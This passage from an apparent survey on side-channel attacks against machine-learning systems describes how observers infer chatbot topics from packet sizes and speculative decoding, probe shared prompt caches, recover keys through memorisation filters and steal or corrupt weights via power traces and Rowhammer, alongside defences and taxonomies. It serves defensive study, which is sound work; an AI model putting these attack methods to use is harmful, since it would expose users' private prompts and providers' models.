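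*NetEcho* did not attack ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on their makers' own websites, because these chatbots combine many tokens and pad the result, producing packets of several thousand bytes. The paper distinguishes seven common ways to build an application, and only this one had full protection. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) likewise reports that batching and padding by the major providers largely stop existing methods of reconstructing dialogue.

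Smaller companies that build on those providers' models may not get the same protection. Suppose a clinic runs a chatbot on its own server and gets the answers from a provider that pads its packets. The padding protects only the connection between the provider and the clinic. If the clinic's server then forwards the text to the patient's browser one token at a time without padding, an observer near the patient can measure the length of each token.

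### Speculative decoding

Even if every token had the same length, the timing of an answer would reveal something about it. Large models usually produce one token per run, but they can check several proposed tokens in a single run. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model or some other shortcut drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them together. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and continues from there. A stock phrase may come out in one burst of four tokens, while an unusual name takes several rounds. An observer might see bursts of 4, 1, 1 and 3 tokens, a pattern that depends on the text.

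Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, measured these patterns from the gaps between packets. They sent each of two prompts to a model about 100 times, trained a classifier on the timings, and then watched a victim send one of the two. On open-source systems, the classifier was almost always right, compared with 50% for guessing. It also told medical questions from programming questions with over 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, the attack could distinguish particular messages or reveal the user's language.

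A stronger attacker also controls part of the prompt, for instance by running a research tool that passes the user's text to another company's model. Carlini and Nasr used this control to recover phone and credit card numbers on open-source systems.

*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an observer can work out which of 50 known medical questions a patient has asked a chatbot. Network delays blur the gaps between packets, so the observer uses packet sizes to estimate how many tokens each round of speculative decoding produced. The researchers ran Llama 3 8B on a cloud server more than 1,500 miles from the user and recorded the traffic for each question 30 times in advance.

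At a temperature of 0.3, where the model varies its wording little, the attack identified 77.6% of the questions, compared with 2% for guessing and 14.4% for a method based on timing. At a temperature of 1.0, the answers differed more between runs and accuracy fell to 24%.

A real observer won't have a list of the exact questions. When Wei and colleagues had a language model rephrase the questions, accuracy on three other systems fell to between 19 and 40%. They also trained classifiers on questions about 50 common diseases and counted any disease with similar symptoms as correct. The classifiers were right 23 to 36% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. Because they always output one of the 50 diseases, they would also have assigned a disease to a question that had nothing to do with health.

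Speculative decoding can also leak the provider's data. One method, REST, takes its drafts from a store of earlier text, so any tokens that arrive as a correct draft must be in that store. A malicious user who asked for suitable text and watched which tokens arrived together could collect about 200,000 different sequences in three hours from a store of 120,000 conversations. A provider can avoid this by drafting only from public text.

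### Padding and batching

Providers can add meaningless bytes to hide packet sizes, send several tokens at once to hide individual ones, or mix in fake packets. The scores in the table come from *Whisper Leak*, except the fixed-size padding row, which comes from Wei and colleagues' fingerprinting test.

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Cost | Providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding of random length | Score for Microsoft's GPT-4o mini falls from 97.5% to 92.9% | 5 to 8 times as much text data, with up to 48 extra bytes per packet | Cloudflare, OpenAI, Microsoft |
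| Padding to 1,024 bytes | Accuracy falls to 2%, the same as guessing | 230 times as much text data | None named |
| Batches of five tokens | Score for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini falls from 98.2% to 94.8%, and much further for most models | Text appears in jumps | Google, Anthropic and Alibaba use batches of various sizes |
| Fake packets | Score for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini falls from 98.1% to 93.3% | 2 to 3 times as much traffic | None named |

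McDonald and Bar Or consider the remaining risk too small to matter in practice with current methods, even though the attack still scores 92.9%. Their projections partly support this view. Without padding, the attack scored 90% against Microsoft's GPT-4o, and at a recall of 5% only about one flagged conversation in 90 would have been a genuine match. An observer with more data might do better, because random padding doesn't change the timing and only partly hides the sizes.

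Padding every packet to the same size is the only defence in the table that reduced an attack to guessing. The 230-fold increase in size is so large because the text in a packet is only a few bytes long. An answer sent in 500 packets of 1,024 bytes would total about half a megabyte, the size of a photograph on a web page. That is a small burden for one reader on a fast connection, but it adds up for a company that sends billions of answers.

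Batching adds no data, but the reader has to wait for each group of tokens, and sending the whole answer in one batch would end streaming. The protection also varies between systems. When Wei and colleagues combined the output of 20 rounds, the attack's accuracy fell to about 10% for two systems but only to 52% for REST, which had started at 100%. McDonald and Bar Or suspect that the providers that already send tokens in batches do so for efficiency, not security.

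McDonald and Bar Or began informing providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Others declined or never answered. The published scores all predate these fixes. Moving the model into a trusted execution environment would not solve the problem by itself, because the answer still leaves as packets that an observer can measure.

### Prompt caching

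An attacker who cannot see anyone's traffic may still learn about other users by timing the replies to the attacker's own prompts. A language model has to process the whole prompt before it writes the first token of its reply. For each prompt token, it computes lists of numbers called keys and values, which depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 1,000 tokens, the provider can therefore store the keys and values for those tokens when processing the first prompt and reuse them for the second, so the second reply starts sooner.

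If all customers share this cache, a fast reply means somebody has recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) credits the first attack of this kind to Linke Song and colleagues in 2024.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, checked how many commercial services shared their caches. In September and October 2024, they tested 17 providers from two kinds of account. The "victim" sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and the "attacker" then sent one that began with the same 4,750 letters. For comparison, the team also timed entirely new prompts. After collecting 250 times of each kind, they calculated

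D = maximum over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

F(t) is the share of replies that begin within time t. If 80% of replies to possible cache hits begin within 0.3 seconds but only 10% of replies to new prompts do, D is at least 0.7. Without caching, the two curves should be nearly the same.

The team reported caching only if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests. The test prompts were made of random letters, so it was practically impossible for a stranger's prompt to match. The test found caching at eight of the 17 providers, seven of which shared a cache between customers in different organisations.

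OpenAI was one of the seven, but only its embedding model, which turns text into numbers for searching, shared a cache between organisations. Its chat model and Anthropic's shared a cache only within each organisation, as both companies' documentation stated. Gu and colleagues also inferred from the shared cache that the embedding model was a decoder-only transformer, which OpenAI had not disclosed, because only some architectures can reuse work on the beginning of a text when the ending differs. After they informed the providers, at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations.

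Detecting a shared cache is much easier than recovering someone's prompt. To detect caching, the team had planted the prompts itself and could average over hundreds of them. It also tried to recover unknown prompts one token at a time, but failed because it could not reliably detect a single extra cached token. A wrong guess also ruins every guess after it. An attacker who tries 10,000 possible next tokens and mistakes only 1% of the misses for hits gets about 100 false hits and at most one real one. Repeating the measurement doesn't easily help, because the attacker's first attempt puts the guess into the cache.

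Attacks work better in a laboratory, where the attacker can clear the cache between attempts. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) tested three published attacks on models of different sizes.

| Attack | What the attacker looks for | Qwen, 1.8 billion weights | Llama, 8 billion | DeepSeek, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EarlyBird | One token out of 467 | 6.2% | 33.4% | 92.4% |
| InputSnatch | A name and a condition, out of 250,000 pairs | 0% | 34.2% | 59.4% |
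| OptiLeak | One sensitive token, with up to 10,000 candidates | 67.6% | 81.8% | 68.8% |

Random guessing would find the EarlyBird token about 0.2% of the time and the InputSnatch pair almost never. Both attacks measure how long the first token takes to arrive. They work better on larger models, which take longer to process a prompt, so a cache hit saves more time. OptiLeak sends many guesses at once and watches the order of the replies, because the server prioritizes prompts with the longest cached beginning. In the main tests, the server handled only one request at a time, which gave the attacker unusually clear measurements. The results show that the leak can expose short secrets in a known template, but they don't measure how often an attacker would succeed against a busy commercial service.

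### Separate caches

The simplest defence is to give each customer a separate cache, so that no customer can get a cache hit on another's prompt. In Yan and Zhang's tests, this cut the success of all three attacks to 1% or less. It also raised the typical wait for the first token by 44 to 46% on the 14-billion-weight model, and roughly tripled it when many customers wanted the same text and the GPU was fully loaded.

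Gu and colleagues had expected separate caches to keep most of the benefit, because strangers' prompts rarely begin with the same long text. Both views can be right, because separate caches lose little of the benefit for private conversations but much of it for a service whose users all start from the same long instructions or document.

Yan and Zhang propose keeping the shared cache and delaying the answer, so that a hit looks like a miss. The GPU still saves the work and can use the time for other requests. To avoid delaying everyone, their system looks for the behaviour that an attack requires. If a secret contains H bits of information and each reply reveals at most C bits, the attacker needs at least about

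k = H / C

queries. A random six-digit code contains about 20 bits, so an attacker who learns one bit per reply needs at least 20 queries, and far more if each query tests only one code. An ordinary user has no reason to try dozens of different endings after the same sensitive beginning.

The system counts these endings and by default starts the delays after the first one. In the test, a normal user waited 150 milliseconds for the first token. Once an attack was under way, anyone using the same beginning, including legitimate users, waited 418 milliseconds. The success rates of the three attacks fell to 0.4% or less. The provider still has to decide which beginnings are sensitive, and missing one would leave a secret unprotected.

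### Programs on the same machine

Some people run a model on their own computer so that their data never crosses a network or reaches a provider. This doesn't protect the data from other programs on that computer. The operating system stops a malicious program from reading the model's memory, but the program still shares the processor and its cache with the model.

*Shape and Substance* (Hadad and Guri, 2026) cites two attacks from 2025 that use the processor's cache to learn the text a local model is handling. A language model first looks up each token in a large table that has one row per token. A spying program that detects which rows have just entered the cache can work out which tokens the model has used. These attacks use the same principle as the cache attacks on model architecture, but they recover the user's text.

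Another attack from 2025, MoEcho, targets mixture-of-experts models. These contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. This saves computation, but it also makes each expert's workload depend on the text. An attacker who can measure how the work is distributed may therefore infer something about the prompt or the answer.

Hadad and Guri's own attack targets models that accept pictures. Older models shrank every picture to the same square. Newer ones preserve its shape by cutting it into a grid of m by n patches and adding a small version of the whole picture, which gives

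number of patches = m × n + 1

A portrait picture in a 1 by 2 grid produces three patches, and a square one in a 2 by 2 grid produces five. On an Intel desktop processor, processing took 49 seconds for the portrait and 111 seconds for the square. A program without administrator rights can measure this difference by timing how long the processor stays busy, and this measurement revealed the picture's shape every time.

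To learn more about the content, the attacker counts cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. Detailed pictures caused slightly more misses. An X-ray caused 17.9 billion, compared with 17.6 billion for a page of text. Some Linux systems let ordinary programs read these counts, while others restrict them to administrators.

Hadad and Guri tested the two measurements together on computer-generated stand-ins for four kinds of picture. Medical reports and chest X-rays were in portrait format, while encrypted data and technical drawings were square. The classifier was right 84% of the time. Shape alone narrows the choice to two classes, so 50% is a fairer baseline than the 25% expected from guessing among all four.

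The classifier found 93% of the X-rays but mistook 27% of the medical reports for X-rays. In a clinic where ten of every 1,000 portrait-oriented pictures were X-rays and the rest were reports, it would flag about nine X-rays and 267 reports. On an AMD processor with a cache about twice as large, the difference in cache misses disappeared, though the processing time still revealed the picture's shape.

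Padding works here too, but it adds much more overhead than padding a network packet. If the model processed five patches for every picture, a portrait would take 111 seconds instead of 49, about 126% longer. Hadad and Guri suggest a privacy mode that needs less computation by shrinking every picture to the same size, as older models did, although the model would then receive less detail. Restricting access to the cache-miss counts is easier and adds almost no overhead, but it would not hide how long the processor stays busy.

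## Where side channels belong in the classification

NIST, Japan's AI Safety Institute, MITRE and OWASP all publish lists of attacks on AI systems, but they disagree on where side channels belong. NIST treats them as a technique for stealing models, while the Japanese institute treats them as a separate type of attack. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, groups them with conventional break-ins. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, describes model theft only in terms of queries. The placement matters because companies use such lists to decide what to test and which defences to buy.

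### NIST's scope and its exception

NIST leaves attacks on the platform beneath a model to traditional cybersecurity. An attack with a power probe seems to be a clear example, since correlation analysis recovers a network's weights in much the same way as a cipher's key. Yet Vassilev and colleagues discuss side channels in their pages on model extraction. They first describe extraction as something an attacker does by submitting queries to a commercial service, then list three techniques: calculating the weights algebraically, training a copy on the answers, and using side-channel information. The third technique does not always fit that description, because an attacker with a probe may only need to know the inputs that other people send.

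Vassilev and colleagues mention side channels again when discussing defences. They suggest more robust architectures but warn that well-resourced attackers can get around them. The document's glossary also covers Rowhammer, an attack that disturbs a computer's memory. According to the *rowhammer attack* entry, the attacker must control an ordinary program on the machine that runs the victim's model. This access requirement matches none of NIST's six attacker capabilities.

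Side-channel attacks fit easily into NIST's list of attacker goals. NIST defines a privacy compromise as any unintended leak of restricted information from the system, including its training data, weights or architecture. This covers attackers who measure the hardware with a probe as well as those who query the model through an account.

### A class of its own in Japan

AISI Japan's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026) sorts attacks into 12 types according to whether they target the training process, the model itself, its inputs or its outputs. Side-channel attacks are one of the types in the model group. Model extraction is a separate type in the output group because the attacker learns from the model's answers. Stealing the same weights is therefore model extraction if the attacker uses queries, but a side-channel attack if the attacker uses a probe. NIST would classify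 both as model extraction.

The Japanese list also records what access each published attack needed.

| Effect of the side-channel attack | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Leaks the model | Physical memory, or the device itself |
| Leaks training data | Physical memory and many queries |
| Leaks a user's input | Physical memory and many queries, a shared software library for mixture-of-experts models, the processor's cache, or control of the software that manages virtual machines |
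| Leaks the model's output | A shared library for mixture-of-experts models, or the processor's cache |
| Makes the model malfunction | Physical memory (sometimes with many queries), or GPU memory |

The first four effects violate confidentiality and the last violates integrity, so attacks of this type have no single goal. In all of them, the attacker works through the hardware or software that runs the model.

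Including side-channel attacks is slightly awkward under the institute's own definition of its scope, which covers attacks that intervene in training or inference, or that exploit or tamper with inputs and outputs. The definition excludes stealing a model through a vulnerable network device because the thief does neither. But a magnetic sensor beside a power cable doesn't intervene in inference either. The definition fits attackers who choose the model's inputs better than it fits those who only take measurements.

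### MITRE and OWASP

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) catalogues methods for attacking AI systems. Release 2026.07 groups them under 16 tactics, which are the attacker's aims at different stages, such as gaining a foothold or stealing data. One tactic, AI Model Access, covers how an attacker gains access to a model, separately from how they later use it. This access ranges from full knowledge of the model's internals to access to the physical place where its data is collected. Access to that place describes someone holding an altered road sign in front of a camera, but not someone with a probe on the chip. MITRE adds that reaching a model may require access to the system that houses it, which could include access with a probe.

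The entries for theft are narrower. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* covers membership inference, model inversion and model extraction, all through the interface that customers use. MITRE's *Extract AI Model* defines extraction as collecting the answers to repeated queries and training a separate model on them. This definition excludes weights that an attacker recovers with a probe or calculates algebraically from queries, because neither method involves training a model. By contrast, MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* treats the interface only as a form of access and lists several uses for it, such as identifying the model's family, testing an attack or evading the model. A similar entry for access by measurement would fit that pattern.

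ATLAS also changes quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and gained more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques from one project, which extended its coverage of agents and language models.

OWASP divides attacks by whether the attacker uses the model normally or breaks into the system around it. Its *Runtime conventional security threats* puts side channels in the second group, under "direct runtime model leak", together with copying the weights out of a live system's memory. According to the entry, a side-channel attacker may get only some details, such as the model's structure, a few parameter values or the type of data it processes.

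The advice OWASP gives with this placement is mixed. It recommends trusted execution environments (TEEs) against side channels, although Sander and colleagues copied decision trees from inside them. It also suggests shielding and random delays, but calls the delays "masking", a word hardware designers normally use for a different defence.

Neither of OWASP's two relevant entries fully covers side-channel leaks of users' prompts. The entry on side channels covers leaks of the model. The entry on leaked inputs covers attacks on stored or transmitted data and recommends encryption, but encryption doesn't hide the packet sizes that reveal a chatbot user's topic.

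### One goal by two routes

If a side channel is a means of access and not a goal, an attacker should be able to pursue the same goal with or without one. Sanjaya and Mishra (2026) tried this with membership inference in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*. They trained small image classifiers on 2,000 pictures each, ran them on two kinds of microcontroller, and tested whether an attacker could tell which pictures were in the training data.

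They compared three attackers. One sees the classifier's probability for each of ten classes and another sees only the label it chooses. The third sees neither, but measures the power the chip uses. This attacker can submit pictures to the device, knows the architecture and the correct label of each picture, and owns an identical device for practice. The power attack has four steps:

1. Train four shadow models on similar data, run them on the practice device and record 16,000 traces, half of them for pictures that the shadow model trained on. Each trace is the average of five recordings.
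2. Find the moments at which the traces of members and non-members differ most.
3. Keep the part of the trace around those moments, compress it to 50 numbers and train a classifier to recognise members.
4. Record the target device while it processes the picture in question, and apply the classifier.

For the second step, Sanjaya and Mishra fit a bell curve to the members' readings at each moment and another to the non-members' readings. They measure the gap with a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution stands in for another:

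D = ½ [KL(p_in ‖ p_out) + KL(p_out ‖ p_in)]

If both curves have the same standard deviation σ, this simplifies to

D = (μ_in − μ_out)² / 2σ²

where μ_in and μ_out are the two averages. If they differ by half a standard deviation, D is 0.125, and if they differ by a whole one, D is 0.5. The largest values came at the end of inference, when the chip compares the ten final scores to pick a label. On the faster chip, the last 0.19 milliseconds of the trace were enough for the attack.

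The table gives the results for fully connected networks on that chip. The last three columns show the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member (0.5 for guessing).

| Pictures | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures | Attack using probabilities | Attack using the label | Attack using power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
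| MNIST (digits) | 100% | 92% | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 99.9% | 83% | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85% | 25% | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| CINIC-10 | 94% | 19% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Across both chips and two kinds of network, the power attack beat the label attack in 11 of 16 comparisons but never beat the attack that used probabilities, apparently because a trace contains a blurred version of the output. From the trace alone, Sanjaya and Mishra correctly identified the CINIC-10 classifier's chosen label 62% of the time, compared with 11% for always guessing the most common label.

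The AUC of 0.91 overstates the danger. The classifier labels only 19% of new pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. An attacker who could see its labels could guess "member" whenever the label was correct. On an even mix of members and non-members, this rule would be right about 87% of the time, compared with 83% for the power attack. When Sanjaya and Mishra used only pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, the AUC fell to 0.69.

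The digit classifier is the closest of the four to a usable product. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the power attack found 1.4% of its training-set members and the attack with full probabilities found 1.6%, both only slightly more than the 1% that guessing would find.

Another of their experiments separates the effect of the hardware from that of the training. The team trained the digit classifier on different numbers of pictures and ran every version on the same chips. With 200 training pictures, the classifier did 30 percentage points worse on new pictures than on familiar ones, and the power attack scored 0.79. With 5,000 training pictures, the gap shrank to 5 points and the score fell to 0.57, the same as for the attack that used probabilities. The hardware was unchanged, but the classifier treated new and familiar pictures more alike, which left less difference for either attack to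 detect.

To choose defences, a company needs to know both what the attacker wants and how they observe the model. Vassilev and colleagues note that the guarantee of differential privacy still holds after any further processing of the result. Running the trained weights on a chip is further processing, so the guarantee also limits what an attacker can learn from a power trace of inference about whether a record was in the training data. But hiding the model's output probabilities hinders only an attacker who relies on its answers, and shuffling the chip's operations hinders only one with a probe.

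Sanjaya and Mishra cite earlier membership attacks that used timing, a GPU's performance counters or a phone's energy readings. A model's architecture and weights can also leak through either queries or measurements. This evidence supports classifying side channels as a means of access, though some goals depend on them more than others. A model's answers to one customer don't normally contain another customer's prompt, so an attacker who wants that prompt usually has to observe something other than those answers.

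### Leaks through filters

In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) use the term differently, to mean parts of the surrounding system, such as filters, that let an attacker learn far more than the model alone would reveal. The attacker sends ordinary queries and sometimes adds examples to the training data, but does not measure power or timing.

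One attack exploits deduplication, the removal of repeated examples before training. Developers do this partly for privacy, because models memorise repeated data more easily. Suppose a system deletes all copies of any repeated example, and an attacker wants to know whether a certain picture of a cat is in the training data. The attacker contributes a copy labelled "dog". If the original is there, the system deletes both pictures. Otherwise the attacker's copy stays, and the model tends to memorise it because the label is odd. The attacker then queries the finished model, and if it hasn't learned the false label, the original was in the data.

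With one added picture, this attack found 98% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, compared with 2.7% for LiRA, which uses only queries. When the system kept one copy of each repeated picture, it kept the attacker's copy half the time even if the original was present, and the attack found only 41%. When the system also removed near-duplicates but kept one of them, Debenedetti and colleagues added eight pictures that each resembled the target but not one another, and the attack found 90%.

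Deduplication can also undermine differential privacy. The team added 256 near-duplicates of one picture, so that the presence of that picture decided whether the near-duplicates stayed in the data. Ordinary analysis of the training step gave ε = 1, but the attack showed that ε for the whole system was at least 7.5. That raises the cap on an attack's success rate from roughly 2.7 times its false-positive rate to at least 1,800 times. The protection against power traces described above also holds only if the calculation of ε includes every step that depends on the training data.

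A second attack exploits filters that stop a language model from repeating its training data word for word, since any text the model can still write is not in that data. The attacker tests a guess by repeating it many times in the prompt, which would normally lead the model to write it again. If the model doesn't, the filter has probably blocked the text. Debenedetti and colleagues simulated such a filter for GPT-Neo, a family of public language models, and put 1,000 secret cryptographic keys on its list of blocked text. They recovered about 90% of the keys, using roughly 340,000 queries on average. The model had never trained on these keys, so all the information came from the filter.

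In the third example, a security filter logs all customers' queries and rejects any that closely resemble an earlier one. An attacker can submit a picture and learn from a rejection that somebody has submitted it before. In a test with 2,000 pictures, half of them already in the log, the attack correctly identified whether each one had been logged.

The attacker capabilities in NIST's classification already cover all three attacks, which require query access and, for deduplication, control of some training data. The attacker reads an answer or a refusal, which the system is designed to send. Debenedetti and colleagues distinguish their attacks from physical side channels and compare them to attacks on encryption that exploit error messages. Timing a shared prompt cache also requires only an account, but there the attacker measures the response time and ignores the answer. Distance from the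 machine is therefore a poor test for side-channel attacks. A clearer test is whether the attacker reads the system's output or a by-product of producing it.

### Reading memory and changing it

Rowhammer is harder to place because an attacker can use it either to read a model's weights or to change them. A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip refreshes every row several times a second. If a program reads one row often enough between refreshes, it can disturb the cells in the next row until a bit flips, even without permission to access that row.

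An attacker can read a secret because a weak cell's chance of flipping depends partly on the bits stored beside it. They place a row of their own data next to the victim's, disturb their own row repeatedly and check which of its bits have flipped. This leaves the victim's data unchanged. DeepSteal, an attack that Adnan Siraj Rakin and colleagues published in 2022, recovered part of a network's weights this way and filled in the rest by training. Knowing just the top three bits of an 8-bit weight reduces its possible values from 256 to 32. On CIFAR-10, DeepSteal's copies of some networks were more than 90% accurate.

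GPUHammer, published by Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar in 2025, changes a model's weights by flipping bits in a graphics card's memory. A single flip can do a lot of damage, depending on which bit it hits. In the usual 16-bit format, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 gives about 0.5005, which hardly matters. Flipping the top bit of the exponent gives 32,768, and a weight that large dominates every sum it enters. The researchers produced eight flips in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 and showed that such flips could lower an image classifier's accuracy by up to 80 percentage points.

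AISI Japan lists both attacks as side channels, one causing model leakage and the other model malfunction. One argument for this grouping is that both exploit the same weakness in memory, so memory that resisted the disturbance would stop both. Debenedetti and colleagues also count fault injection, which deliberately causes hardware errors, among the physical side channels that reveal weights.

But GPUHammer is not a side channel, because it carries no information out of the system. In NIST's terms, its attacker gains control of the model. OWASP's more exact category is "direct runtime model poisoning", which covers anyone who alters a live model's parameters. The distinction matters for defence because OWASP recommends checksums, short codes calculated from the stored weights that stop matching if a weight changes. A checksum could reveal GPUHammer's flips but would not detect DeepSteal,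 which leaves the weights unchanged. It makes more sense to treat Rowhammer as a technique and classify each attack by what it does to the model.

### Exclusion, a separate class or a new capability

The most consistent reading of NIST's scope would leave side channels out altogether, because recovering weights with a probe does not exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. The BarraCUDA attack worked even though its target had random weights and had learned nothing. Hardware security specialists also have their own methods and standards for measuring leaks.

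Membership inference from power measurements, however, does not meet that test for exclusion, because it depends on how differently the model treats training data and new data. Applied strictly, the rule would keep this attack in the field and exclude weight recovery, even if both attackers used the same probe on the same chip. Some leaks also come from design choices specific to AI services, such as streaming answers token by token or drafting tokens with a smaller model. A general list of hardware attacks is unlikely to cover these leaks.

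Giving side channels a separate class, as Japan does, makes them easier to find, since a company that works through the 12 types will have to consider whether side channels apply. A separate class also suits specialists, who need more detail than a general scheme can hold. *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (Horvath, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) presents a taxonomy of physical attacks alone, and notes that they vary greatly with the hardware and assume different kinds of attacker. The drawbacks are that model theft appears in two places and that attacks with little in common, such as GPUHammer and a cache attack on somebody's prompts, share one label.

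The evidence best supports adding measurement to NIST's list of attacker capabilities. Membership inference would remain one class, whether the attacker uses query access alone or combines it with measurement. The new capability would also cover an observer on a Wi-Fi network who cannot query the victim's conversation. It would need levels because the access required for measurement varies so much.

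| What the attacker can measure | What it has revealed | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Delays in replies to their own queries | Whether someone recently sent a similar prompt | A customer |
| Size and timing of encrypted packets | Topics of conversations | Someone on the same network, or an internet provider |
| Activity on a shared processor | Layer sizes | Another customer of the same cloud |
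| What the operating system can record | Decision trees in protected hardware | The cloud provider |
| Power use or electromagnetic fields | Weights, membership | Someone with access to the device |

This arrangement would leave side channels without a heading of their own, so a reader could miss them among the capabilities. An index could solve that problem. NIST's index already lists model poisoning under availability, integrity and supply-chain attacks, with a different identifier each time, and it could do the same for extraction and membership inference carried out by measurement.

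## Why side channels have received less attention

Mohammadi and colleagues wrote their survey because they think side channels are neglected. They argue that researchers have studied these leaks much less in deep learning than in cryptographic hardware. They also argue that most work on deep learning security deals with "algorithmic threats such as adversarial examples" or with cryptographic protections, and overlooks hardware. They give no counts to support either claim. Other evidence suggests that the second claim is right about evasion but only partly right about model theft.

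### Counting the research

AISI Japan cites published examples for each of its 12 types of attack, 122 works in all. Three of the works appear under two types.

| Type of attack | Works cited | Dated 2024 or 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference and other attacks on training or reference data | 30 | 13 |
| Evasion | 23 | 15 |
| Prompt injection | 23 | 16 |
| Side channel | 10 | 9 |
| Data poisoning | 9 | 5 |
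| Model extraction by query | 7 | 1 |
| Six other types together | 23 | 18 |

Side channels rank fourth, with ten works (8%). But four of these, including GPUHammer, describe attacks that only make a model malfunction, so they are fault attacks. Without them, side channels have six works (5%) and rank sixth.

A list like this is weak evidence of how much research exists, because the institute chose examples to illustrate each type. It includes 23 works on evasion, while there are roughly 10,000 papers on adversarial examples. At the same ratio, its ten side-channel works would imply more than 4,000 papers on side-channel attacks against models, far more than the surveys suggest. The list also omits CSI NN and Cache Telepathy, two of the best-known attacks of this kind.

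NIST and the Emerging Technology Observatory do not separate side channels from other attacks in their counts of the whole field, so the comparison here is a rough estimate. Mohammadi and colleagues searched for attacks on deep-learning hardware, mainly from 2020 to 2025, and concentrated on 30 to 40 representative studies. Even if they left out nine papers for every one they kept, the total would be at most 400, and the literature on adversarial examples would still be about 25 times as large.

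The gap is much smaller for model theft. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, classified 76 works that extract models, of which 57 use queries and 19 use side channels. Fifty of the query papers train a copy on the model's answers, and ten use other methods, such as solving equations for the weights (three papers do both). Side channels were the second most common way to extract a model, after training a copy. The survey leaves out papers that use extraction only as a step towards evasion, and including them would raise the share of query attacks. Two years later, Zhao and colleagues treated side channels as one of five main types of extraction and discussed about 15 attacks of that type.

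### Separate communities and definitions

Side-channel attacks seem neglected partly because of where researchers publish them. Of 23 attack studies that Mohammadi and colleagues cite in their survey, ten appeared in conferences or journals on chip design, computer architecture and hardware security. Seven appeared at general conferences on computer security or dependability, and the survey lists the other six as preprints. A researcher who follows only machine-learning conferences would miss most of them.

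The two groups also use different words for the same attack. Oliynyk and colleagues found papers that describe model extraction as copying, duplicating, mimicking or approximating a model, and they note that some side-channel researchers call it "reverse engineering". A search for "model extraction" or "model stealing" can easily miss those papers.

However, the split between research communities does not fully explain why side channels have received less attention than evasion. Mohammadi and colleagues work in electrical engineering and searched where hardware researchers publish, yet they describe a young field with a few dozen representative studies. The communities have also begun to mix. Kraken, the attack on Tensor Cores, appeared in 2026 at a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, and its team includes researchers from both communities.

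Definitions may be another reason, since NIST leaves attacks on the underlying platform to conventional cybersecurity. An older scheme, which Oliynyk and colleagues adapt from Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, lists only two attacker capabilities: control of the test data and control of the training data. It puts all model extraction under control of the test data, although an attacker holding a probe beside a chip may control neither kind of data.

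Little evidence suggests that such definitions deter research on side channels. Oliynyk and colleagues reproduce the scheme and still spend a whole section on side channels. Hardware specialists, who publish most of the attacks, have no reason to follow a machine-learning taxonomy when they choose a topic. The definitions are more likely to affect which papers a survey counts and which attacks a company tests.

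### Access, equipment and time

To fool an image classifier, an attacker usually only needs to send it a picture, but side-channel attackers have traditionally needed more access. Oliynyk and colleagues classify 14 of the 19 side-channel works they cover as requiring hardware access and five as requiring software access, which means running a program on the same machine. One of the 14 involved an attack on a programmable chip that several customers shared remotely, so that count somewhat overstates the need for physical contact.

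Zhao and colleagues describe similar limits. They add that timing attacks work in more settings, but that delays elsewhere in a distributed system can hide the signal.

These limits restrict criminals more than researchers, who can buy the device they want to attack, but they make the results seem less urgent. Any user could try to fool a public image classifier, whereas a paper on an attack that uses a probe beside a chip has to explain how a thief would reach the chip.

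Time and skill are bigger obstacles to side-channel research than the price of equipment. The magnetic sensor used to recover network architectures cost $3, and the circuit board used to break two kinds of protected memory cost about $50. A newcomer to adversarial examples can test a new attack with free software in an afternoon, but BarraCUDA needed ten days of recordings to calculate the weights of one filter.

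Mohammadi and colleagues also say the main drawbacks of statistical power analysis are that it needs many recordings and that they must be aligned precisely. If the recordings are slightly misaligned, the attacker compares the signal from one multiplication with a prediction for another. A badly placed probe can waste days of measurements, whereas an error in adversarial-example software usually takes minutes to find and fix.

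Some query attacks are slow as well. Oliynyk and colleagues describe one in which the attacker trained 10,000 image classifiers with different designs, then trained another model to infer a classifier's design from its answers. The attack was right about details such as the number of layers 80.1% of the time on average, compared with 34.9% for guessing. Training the classifiers took 40 days on a GPU. That is no quicker than many side-channel experiments, but the work runs unattended and another group can repeat it without touching any hardware.

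Simulation could make side-channel research more accessible. Qaiss and colleagues published the code for their simulated power attack, so a student with an ordinary computer can now test a leakage model on a trained network. But a simulation cannot show that a method would work on a real chip, so researchers still have to run slow experiments on hardware.

### Results from one device

Research on adversarial images grew around a few shared datasets and a simple score, robust accuracy, which make it easy to compare teams' results. Side-channel research has no equivalent, because a result depends on the chip, software library, compiler and probe position as well as on the model.

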